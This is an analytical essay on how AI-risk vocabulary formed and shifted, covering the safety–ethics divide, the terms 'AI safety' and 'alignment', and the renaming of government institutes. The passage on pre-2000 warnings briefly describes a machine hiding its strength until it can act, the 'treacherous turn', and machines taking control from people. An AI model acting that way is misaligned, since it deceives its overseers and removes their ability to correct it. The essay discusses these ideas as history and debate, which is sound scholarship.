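Standards of evidence also differ, partly because ethics researchers can interview people whom an algorithm has refused a loan, while safety researchers studying disasters that haven't happened have no victims to interview. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. About 1 percent of safety papers involved studies of people, compared with 10.5 percent of ethics papers.

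Funding may have reinforced the split, since donors such as Open Philanthropy explicitly favoured work on risks from advanced AI while the Ford Foundation supported work on present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list funding and academic disciplines as possible causes but did not test either.

People choose different work partly because they differ morally, for instance over whether to put the worst-off people alive today ahead of those who might live later. But *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies the main disagreement as a factual one about how likely AI is to escape human control, and that seems right. Someone who believed there was a 10 percent chance of everyone dying within a decade would hardly call that risk a distraction, regardless of what she had studied or who paid her.

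Differences in vocabulary also still keep some related research apart. Silva points to papers which found that software for removing toxic language and some methods of training models to behave well are unfair to speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety measures, but the researchers presented them as ethical problems. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. A developer searching for research on "safety" could easily miss the rest.

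Labels also affect how people read each other. Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that he considered machines that outsmart and replace people a greater danger than biased ones, but that present discrimination also needed urgent action. Häggström quotes the whole sentence, while Silva quotes only the comparison, as evidence that people worried about extinction do not take discrimination seriously.

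Häggström observes that demands that the other side be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of hostile papers is consistent with this. But *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that many on the ethics side believe their opponents have more money and better access to government. If they are right, the asymmetry is unsurprising, since people who are getting what they want have less reason to complain.

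### Proposals for reconciliation

Baum wanted to replace the two factions with "societalists", who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. To illustrate, he rewrote Crawford's paragraph so that it attacked people who celebrate AI as a scientific triumph, and added existential risk to her list of the problems they ignore. Later studies of the division kept the terms "ethics" and "safety". Baum's practical suggestions have lasted better. He argued that officials who learn to regulate today's systems will be more competent to regulate later ones, and that some technical research helps with both. His example of such research is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems, which people in both factions praised.

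Prunkl and Whittlestone made the more modest proposal that researchers should say whether they mean advanced capabilities or distant effects, and state the beliefs behind their priorities. This would have reduced the confusion between Etzioni and his critics, though they would still have disagreed.

Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model could pass only by both resisting attempts to misuse it and treating different groups fairly. They would also like conferences to require technical and social scientists to work together, and to use reviewers from both groups. Even the new association for "safe and ethical" AI, founded to unite safety and ethics, tends to put them in separate tracks in its calls for papers.

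Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with shared problems without trying to change either side's philosophy, because some of the disagreements reflect values that a healthy field should keep. They found 59 papers that already take this approach. Many combine a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, with the ethical question of whose preferences to use. None of the 59 addresses making models robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. They also suggest studying how the two sides' safeguards interfere with each other, as happens when a filter against toxic language silences the people it should protect.

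According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, some people on the ethics side would first want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

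## Attempts to change the vocabulary

The term "AI safety", which names one side in that dispute, began as an attempt to make worries about extinction sound respectable. It was the first of several efforts to change the vocabulary of AI risk. If the early vocabulary was locked in, these efforts should have failed, just as objections to the word "doomer" failed.

### "AI safety", "existential safety" and "alignment"

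David Krueger, an AI researcher who became a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they wanted to give their concern legitimacy by widening it, since "safety" could cover a self-driving car crash as well as a machine that kills everyone. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that both of Baum's factions praised.

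The label "AI safety" did make the subject easier to raise. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length from a 2020 podcast interview with Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Critch said that before 2018 it had been hard to talk about negative outcomes from AI at all, and called making "safety" a normal topic "a huge accomplishment". But people who cared about extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism, and by 2020 this was causing confusion. Critch had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who takes "safety" literally.

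Critch's solution was to use "existential safety" for preserving humanity's existence. He also used "existential risk" for extinction alone, more narrowly than Bostrom, and "societal-scale risks" for other terrible outcomes. People can agree on what extinction is much more easily than on which futures would be equally bad. Krueger likewise says that people popularised "existential safety" to counter the dilution of the term "AI safety". Critch and Krueger co-wrote the report that introduced these distinctions, so their accounts support each other less than they seem to.

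The new term, "existential safety", was useful to specialists but didn't displace "AI safety". Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the British institute, accepted the label "AI safety" for himself but not "existential safety". Krueger says people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety again, while the term still covers other concerns. But hardly any of the safety papers in Silva's count were mainly about catastrophic dangers, so that narrower meaning may describe the worries of people who use the label better than it describes their papers.

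Around the time "safety" was taking on a broader meaning, some of the same people began to use "alignment" for a specific technical problem. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger describes this problem as making an AI system share a person's goals or values closely enough that the person can safely let it act for them. Most AI researchers ignored the problem or thought it silly to talk about a machine's goals.

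Most of the field had dismissed alignment research before GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT. GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not follow instructions, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to start a list of fruits with their French names and let the model continue it. Techniques from alignment research turned such models into products that anyone could use, and alignment quickly became central to the field. In 2021 Krueger wrote in his doctoral thesis that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the popular term for technical work on existential risk.

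But many of the new users took "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want. The original problem was getting a system to *want* to do it, and to keep wanting to once it was powerful enough to do otherwise. When a company calls a model "well aligned", it could mean that the model follows instructions, that it has good values, or that it would still behave well if it were much more capable. It is also unclear from the word whether anyone has checked. Krueger calls the problem of checking "assurance" and considers it unsolved. He points out that all these confusions make the situation sound better than it is. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* similarly complained in 2023 that researchers who spoke of preventing extinction were in practice building a product people would pay for.

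Critch had a different objection to "alignment". Many AI systems could each serve their owners faithfully and still do terrible damage together, just as drivers who each want to get to work on time can pollute a city that none of them wanted to pollute. Critch and Krueger preferred "delegation", which extends more naturally to cases with many people and many systems. That word has not replaced "alignment", which Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now called, uses as the name of a research team.

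The advocates put two new terms into general use without any formal authority, then lost control of what both meant. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The first people to use "safety" found it more respectable than talking about extinction, but some people now avoid the word because it no longer sounds respectable.

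### "AI accidents"

Around 2017 an advocate proposed that people worried about AI should talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents", which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The definition covers a racist sentencing program and a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner. It would also cover a much larger accident, such as a superintelligence destroying humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

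There was a good argument for the proposal to use the word "accident". Someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd may still want to prevent small accidents, so the two sides would disagree only about how severe an accident to worry about. "Accident" also rules out malice, which would help counter the association with the Terminator. A junior civil servant who might be embarrassed to mention extinction in a meeting could mention accidents and let colleagues work out how bad they could get.

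Other advocates foresaw problems with the word "accidents". Researchers might agree to prevent accidents while thinking only of car crashes, and so agree to much less than the advocates believed. If the label attracted funding, university departments might rebrand ordinary work to get it, as chemists had done with nanotechnology. The word also doesn't indicate scale or cover deliberate misuse of AI. One reader asked whether "accidents" would simply acquire the bad associations that "risk" already had, which is roughly what Krueger describes happening to "safety".

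The change never happened, and "risk" is still the usual word. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning of 2023, for example, was a statement on "AI risk". The proposal assumed that the community was small and cohesive enough to change its habits deliberately. But its failure is weak evidence of lock-in, because many advocates seem to have thought the new term was worse.

### Institutes and summits

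Governments have renamed things much faster. On 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich, Britain's technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

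Both statements could be true only if the institute had not been working on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in 2023 that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The table compares that remit and the AI Security Institute's account of its first year of tests with the research agenda it published in May 2025.

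| Subject | Before the new name | After the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes, as part of "dual-use science" |
| AI acting outside human control | Yes, as "autonomous agent capabilities" | Yes, as "autonomous systems" |
| Effects on society | Yes | Yes, as "societal resilience" and "human influence" |
| Crime | In the remit | Yes, with its own team |
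| Bias | In the remit | No |

Sunak's description included bias, but the institute's own list of what it tested did not, unless "impacts on society" covered it. The government may therefore have cancelled a promise more than an existing programme, though that still matters to people who were relying on the promise. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) replied in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of the department would deal with bias, including through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the narrower scope nevertheless left the affected public with fewer ways to challenge decisions.

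Work on loss of control continued. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes 50 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, and calls the institute a team for "AI safety and security research". By February 2026 the institute was supporting 60 alignment projects through a £27 million fund, according to its own announcement. Three months later it headlined a partnership with Microsoft as a way to "strengthen frontier AI safety".

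The institute also gave its most public warning under the new name. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that on the current course AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The institute therefore did not limit itself to threats from spies and criminals after adding "security" to its name.

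Adam Beaumont, the institute's director in 2025, nevertheless said that the remit itself had changed. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) called it "clearer, more focused" and said the new name reflected that. The government seems to have dropped one subject, expanded another and kept most of the rest.

The name change would be hard to convey in Chinese. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes clearer Chinese terms for engineers, points out that *anquan* means both safety and security. A reader of a literal Chinese translation could easily miss the change.

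In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive reports that Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. The word "demonstrable" could be an important restriction, since loss of control over a future system is much harder to demonstrate in advance than a model's skill at hacking.

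Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact for testing. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as evidence of a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition with other countries. Both wrote within weeks of the announcement. The list of weapons and cyber risks supports MacKenzie's reading, though Lutnick's attack on regulation fits Carvao's better.

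The international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The summits dropped the word too. Britain held an AI *Safety* Summit at Bletchley in 2023, France an AI *Action* Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India an AI *Impact* Summit in Delhi in 2026. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could verify that AI is safe, says that each change had its own cause. Together, though, the changes moved public emphasis away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

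Each summit's host chooses its name, so the name can change even if the previous host's views have not. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's final statement, partly because it thought the text avoided "harder questions". But three days after the summit ended, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### "Super Intelligence"

In the most ambitious attempt, President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order directs federal agencies to use the new term but leaves the legal definition alone. Agencies' duties under existing law are therefore unchanged.

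Officials adopted the term within days. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 13 November, after a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, before saying that nobody could rule anything out. People outside the government were less receptive to the term. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) suggests that Mullin might have been half joking, but collects some of the ridicule that followed. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super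 intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

"Superintelligence" already meant a mind far more capable than any human one, a meaning that Bostrom's 2014 book had made widely known. The government now uses the word broadly enough to include a spam filter.

Even sympathetic organisations have not followed the official definition. Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* on 2 November that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was renaming its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". But Hammond reserves "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, and contrasts it with "artificial intelligence", which also covers chess programs and spam filters. Five weeks before the announcement, the government had told its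 agencies to treat the two terms as equivalent.

The order may cause the most trouble for campaigners against superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI calls on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, for a ban on developing "superintelligent AI". An official who has learned the new vocabulary could read this as a demand to ban all AI. There is no sign that the White House intended this confusion, but campaigners may now have to define a word that used to need little explanation.

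### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some advocates want to change the subject of their campaigns as well as the words. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that warning the public about it has not produced a mass movement. They recommend talking about jobs, children and relationships, then using the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe.

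Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and take little interest in dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These findings come from other fields, and they concede that nobody has tested them directly on warnings about AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did influence opinion. They reply that audiences in 1983 knew pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests the obstacle is unfamiliarity more than extinction itself, and AI is becoming more familiar every year.

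The paper's search data supports the same conclusion. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The paper warns that searches are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political interest.

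The direct evidence is a message test. On 20 and 21 October 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Every message therefore appeared about

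1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,540

times, which is plenty for a reliable ranking of these 18 messages. Jobs came first, followed by children. Existential risk came last.

A ranking can't show how well any message works by itself. Existential risk could have come last among the 18 messages whether all 1,063 people would have signed a petition after reading any of them or none would have. Respondents also only reported what would move them to act, and were not given a real petition to sign.

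Survey results depend heavily on whether people have to choose between dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of June 2025, which covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships. So when people rate the dangers separately, they worry about losing control roughly as much as about jobs. They rank extinction lower only when they have to weigh the dangers against each other. Forced-choice results are relevant to campaigners, who have to compete with other issues for a slot on the evening news, but they don't show that the public rejects the warning.

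Three messages are also very few for a whole theme. One message about mental health, in which a person says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average from about zero to well below zero. A better-written warning about extinction might also have changed the extinction theme's result.

Messages about concrete harms didn't consistently do better than messages about catastrophes either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among older people and Trump voters, while messages about inequality were more often among the least persuasive. The abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst among some other groups.

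None of this makes the basic finding unlikely. The elections a year later fit it fairly well, since candidates talked far more about the cost of living and data centers than about extinction. But in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the "Doomsday" packet lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society, so extinction warnings can evidently change minds. The two studies measured different things. The ideal test would randomly give people one kind of message or the other and record what they did over the following months.

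The more serious objection is about honesty. An advocate who thinks there's a 10 percent chance that everyone will die within a decade, but talks to voters only about chatbots and children, hasn't lied, but she has left out her main reason for caring. Voters who find out later may wonder what else she left out. Critch objected to "AI safety" as a euphemism partly because it stopped people from saying what they meant.

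Trippenbach and colleagues could answer that harm to children and jobs is real, that they would want to prevent it anyway, and that every campaign starts with what its audience cares about. This is a good defence as long as the same remedies address both kinds of danger, as mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers could. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at parental controls. A voter worried about her son's chatbot would be satisfied with that, and advocates would then have to explain that they had wanted something else all along.

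ControlAI, by contrast, does not soften its language. Its home page says that, according to top experts, AI poses "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war".

### Who can rename what

These cases seem to support a simple rule that only bodies with formal authority can rename things quickly. Kyle did so with one speech and Trump with one signature, while the term "AI accidents", proposed by advocates, did not catch on.

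It is unfair to compare Kyle's renaming of the institute with the advocates' attempt to rename an idea, because anyone can rename an organisation they run. The Foundation for American Innovation has no authority over anyone else, yet it renamed its policy programme just as easily.

Formal authority can even make renaming slower. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the British institute has no statutory basis, so ministers could change its name and scope without asking Parliament. The lack of a statute also limits its power over companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute cannot legally compel them to share their models and depends on their goodwill. If Parliament had given the institute legal powers under the name "AI Safety Institute", Kyle would probably have needed new legislation to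 change the name, as California would to remove "frontier" from its law.

"Super Intelligence" is best compared with the advocates' two successes, "AI safety" and "alignment", because in all three cases someone wanted other people to use a new term for an idea. The White House got its term adopted much faster, but so far mainly by people who work for the president. "AI safety" and "alignment" took years to catch on but spread much further, because researchers and companies found them useful. "Alignment" spread when firms needed a name for the work that made their products follow instructions.

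Terms changed meaning whether they were backed by authority or adopted because they were useful. Companies came to use "alignment" more loosely, and Hammond narrowed the meaning of "Super Intelligence" within weeks. A future president could withdraw Trump's order by signing another, and unless that happens it will not be clear whether anyone uses "SI" by choice.

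## Did a few early voices fix the terms of debate?

Some attempts to rename AI risk worked and others failed, so they don't settle whether the early vocabulary is locked in. The argument that it is locked in needs four premises:

1. A handful of people, above all Bostrom and Yudkowsky, supplied the early vocabulary.
2. It spread because it was early, and not because it fitted the facts better than other words.
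3. Its use then reinforced itself through funding, institutions and the habits of the press.
4. Later advocates wanted other terms and could not get them accepted.

The argument fails if any of these four premises is false. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This is a slightly unfair way to assess a historical claim, since almost any explanation looks unlikely when split into enough parts. A weaker claim could also be true, namely that a few people supplied words that institutions then kept in use, but the words spread because they were good ones.

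### Warnings before 2000

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on the planet, and proposed destroying every machine. His prediction is the first entry in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), which lists new ideas about dangerous machines up to 1993. Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, concluded that the ideas had passed from person to person over many decades, changing along the way, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men". The table gives four examples.

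| Idea | Early version | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that design better machines soon leave people behind | I. J. Good, 1959 | Intelligence explosion (Good) |
| A machine follows its instructions to a result nobody wanted | Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, 1947 | Perverse instantiation (Bostrom) |
| A machine hides its strength until it can act safely | Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | Treacherous turn (Bostrom) |
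| Superhuman machines lead to a single power ruling the world | Cade, 1966 | Singleton (Bostrom) |

Bostrom named three of these ideas but originated none of them. The first premise therefore seems fairly well supported for vocabulary but poorly supported for ideas. Muehlhauser searched old works for ideas that later became important and described them in the later terms, which makes the old ideas look closer to the later ones than they were. One reader complained that the list was cherry-picked because it left out the sceptics.

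Two of the early warnings came from eminent mathematicians. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave a more detailed argument in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began with programs that learned to play draughts and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener thought people could probably work out eventually why such a machine did what it did, but it acts much faster than they can think, so they might understand a mistake only after the damage was done. He concluded that our understanding of machines has to improve in step with their performance.

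One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence is likewise told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the world into them. The bottle factory ruins only its owner, but Wiener also described a larger disaster, in which a machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules wins on points but the nation does not survive.

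These writers were not fully independent of each other. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had worked with Turing during the war. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularized the word "singularity", drew heavily on Good, according to Burden et al. But Wiener's argument did not depend on Butler. He pointed out that the machines of Butler's time supplied only power and were much less dangerous, and he took his own evidence from programs that learned. Someone who watched a program beat the world champion at Go in the 2010s could have reasoned the same way without reading any of these writers. So the idea would probably have returned without Bostrom or Yudkowsky, though perhaps in different words.

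It is harder to say which remedy would have come with this view of the problem. Butler wanted to destroy the machines, while Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but thought we had little choice but to build them, because sooner or later a virus or an asteroid would threaten it too. In Entman's terms, these writers framed the same problem differently because they proposed different remedies.

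In 1970, Good also proposed an association to study the subject, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute 30 years after that proposal. According to Burden et al., the first online communities and research centres devoted to the problem appeared in the 2000s, along with more standard terms. Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have mattered most as organisers, since earlier writers had supplied plenty of ideas but no place to keep discussing them.

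### Early or apt?

Being early was not enough to make a term last, and anyone who looks only at the surviving terms will overestimate the advantage of being first. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" gave way to "superintelligence". Yudkowsky wanted "Friendly" AI to act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, but researchers now mostly say "aligned" instead of "Friendly". In 2012 the Singularity Institute dropped "singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

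The ideas behind the vocabulary changed too. Burden et al. summarise the standard argument in 2014, which held that AI would improve in a sudden jump, producing a single superintelligence that pursued goals and could dominate the world. Almost any goal would give it reasons to seize resources, so catastrophe would follow unless its designers were very careful.

People within the field then criticised nearly every step:

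- Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version usually comes before any new technology, and a study of past inventions found that sudden jumps were rare.
- Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI might consist of many limited services instead of one general agent.
- Ben Garfinkel doubted that we can learn much from the fact that most *possible* goals are dangerous. Most possible aeroplane designs have at least one window open, but manufacturers don't build those.

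Burden et al. think a plausible case for existential risk remains. Researchers also added other dangers to the debate, such as deliberate misuse and AI that makes nuclear war more likely. Because "superintelligence" was vague, many switched to "transformative AI", which describes a system by its effects on the world instead of its intellect.

So the early writers did not fix what specialists believe, but they may have had a more lasting effect on everyone else. Burden et al. note that most people remember *Superintelligence* for one scenario, in which a single machine suddenly surpasses its makers, although the book contains many others. If the public still pictures the danger that way after specialists have partly moved on, that would be good evidence for the second premise, because the picture would have lasted longer than some of the reasons for it. But Burden et al. are only giving an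 impression of what readers remember, and a single villain is easy to remember regardless of who describes it first.

### One speech in Strasbourg

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) claim in *AI going rogue?* that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "creating political lock-in effects". Their examples include a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission; the appointment of Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; and SB 1047, the Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft.

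These are examples of influence. Lock-in would mean that a politician who preferred other words would be worse off for using them, and none of the examples is evidence for or against that. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also say that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. That claim is odd, because Andreessen is a prominent accelerationist.

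The claim that a few early voices fixed the terms of debate comes from the introduction to a study by Bareis and colleagues, which examined a different question. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers to find out what researchers assume about AI and existential risk. They found a "fragmented discourse", in which some researchers measure AI by its performance against people while others expect it to become conscious. People who use the same terms can still disagree, but this fragmentation would be surprising if a few early voices had fixed the terms. Bareis and colleagues also found the papers by searching for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", so the sample can't show how common those phrases are compared with others.

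In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, some fifteen weeks after its publication. She also called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported. Because she repeated the sentence and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", the speech is about as strong as evidence gets that one use of a phrase caused another.

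But a single speech can't show that the phrase reinforced itself. The speech would have to make it easier or more necessary for later speakers to talk about extinction. Von der Leyen is the obvious person to check. In September 2025 she presented new technologies and AI as a pillar of Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to capitalise on development of artificial intelligence*. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) adds that the 2025 address called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence".

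A year later she said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. She also offered to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how to "pace the frontier". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech, lists this offer alongside plans for AI in health, transport and farming. In the *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026) itself, she spoke of the effect of the "dizzying speed" of technological change on jobs and livelihoods.

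Her emphasis moved from extinction to independence and then to the pace of development. Soares and Jahangir note that the last change came while industry leaders were warning about safety. This pattern looks more like Page's forgetting urn, in which only recent speech has influence, than like lock-in. The word "frontier" survived, but it was only a few years old.

### Money and institutions

The history of funding offers better evidence of self-reinforcement. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, reports that a boom in cryptocurrency prices in 2017 led several newly rich people to give money to Yudkowsky's institute. The Long-Term Future Fund launched the same year, as did the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, whose grants programme was funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Initiative's name gives its staff and applicants a reason to keep saying "existential risk". The cryptocurrency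 boom is also the sort of accident that theories of path dependence emphasise, since it had nothing to do with whether the early writers were right.

Still, donors who feared that AI might kill everyone would presumably have funded work on the problem under another name, and many did fund it as "AI safety". The money clearly helped the concern last, but its effect on the vocabulary is less certain.

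### A forum changes the subject

If habit and institutions hold the early framing in place, it should persist most strongly on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky helped to start. Researchers tested something close to this with 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. They classified posts as "abstract" if they discussed future threats, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and as "tangible" if they discussed the misuse of existing systems, for instance to write malware.

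The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind and used software to measure which set each post resembled more. The share of posts closer to the tangible set rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent after it. The shift around the release of GPT-4 was smaller but in the same direction.

The software agreed with the joint verdict of human readers on 85 percent of a sample of 40 posts. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, the share it reports is

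0.15 + 0.70 × (true share),

because it mislabels 15 percent of abstract posts as tangible and correctly labels 85 percent of tangible ones. The true share would then have risen from about 19 to 35 percent, or 16 points instead of 11. Random errors make the shift look smaller than it was.

Other errors could exaggerate it. One of the model sentences for tangible risk said that people can jailbreak ChatGPT, or trick it into ignoring its safety rules. The software might therefore have rated a post about superintelligence that mentioned ChatGPT in passing as more tangible than the same argument made before ChatGPT existed.

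Even if the whole shift is real, most posts were still abstract afterwards. "Tangible" risk meant mainly malware and weapons, not the discrimination and surveillance that concern the AI ethics community. Because the researchers selected posts by the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment", they could not have noticed people giving up those terms. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the forum's early framing did not stop its members from responding to new technology, but it doesn't show whether they wanted new terms.

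### Whose language was consistent?

In a talk at Cambridge, *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) sampled 300,000 words about AI from the EU, Britain and the United States. Much of the sample came from legislative committees, where ministers, officials, companies, campaigners and academics speak on the same subject. Stone sorted the language into 22 "narrative frames", which are families of metaphor and so narrower than frames in Entman's sense.

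Companies were very consistent and mostly spoke of a race, with competitors, obstacles and a prize. Civil servants also regularly described a journey, with steps, paths and milestones. Advocates and academics often spoke of war, but they also used images of journeys, buildings, ecosystems and much else, without settling on any.

Stone found nearly the reverse of what one would expect if early advocates had fixed the terms of debate, which is that their successors would be the disciplined speakers and everyone else would borrow from them. But the result doesn't rule out another kind of influence, because people can discuss extinction in any of these metaphors. The race metaphor can advertise a company's progress or warn against it. Dario Amodei, whom Stone quotes as an example of the race frame, was asking for safety tests at "regular checkpoints" while companies "race to be the first". Jacob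 Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 also accused companies of "racing" to superintelligence.

Stone thinks companies choose their metaphors deliberately and advocates accidentally push the public towards those metaphors. Talk of war makes people look for an enemy. Advocates name Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, big companies or AI itself, but none of these seems wicked enough to most people. The public then settles on a foreign power such as China, and a race to beat China starts to look sensible.

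The hypothesis is interesting, but a record of who used which metaphor can't establish it. Stone's evidence about the public consisted of social media comments on the proceedings, and people who write those are hardly typical. The companies' consistency is also weak evidence of a plan, because a small group of firms in the same business may talk alike simply because they compete for the same customers. Stone also finds civil servants similarly consistent, though they have nothing to sell.

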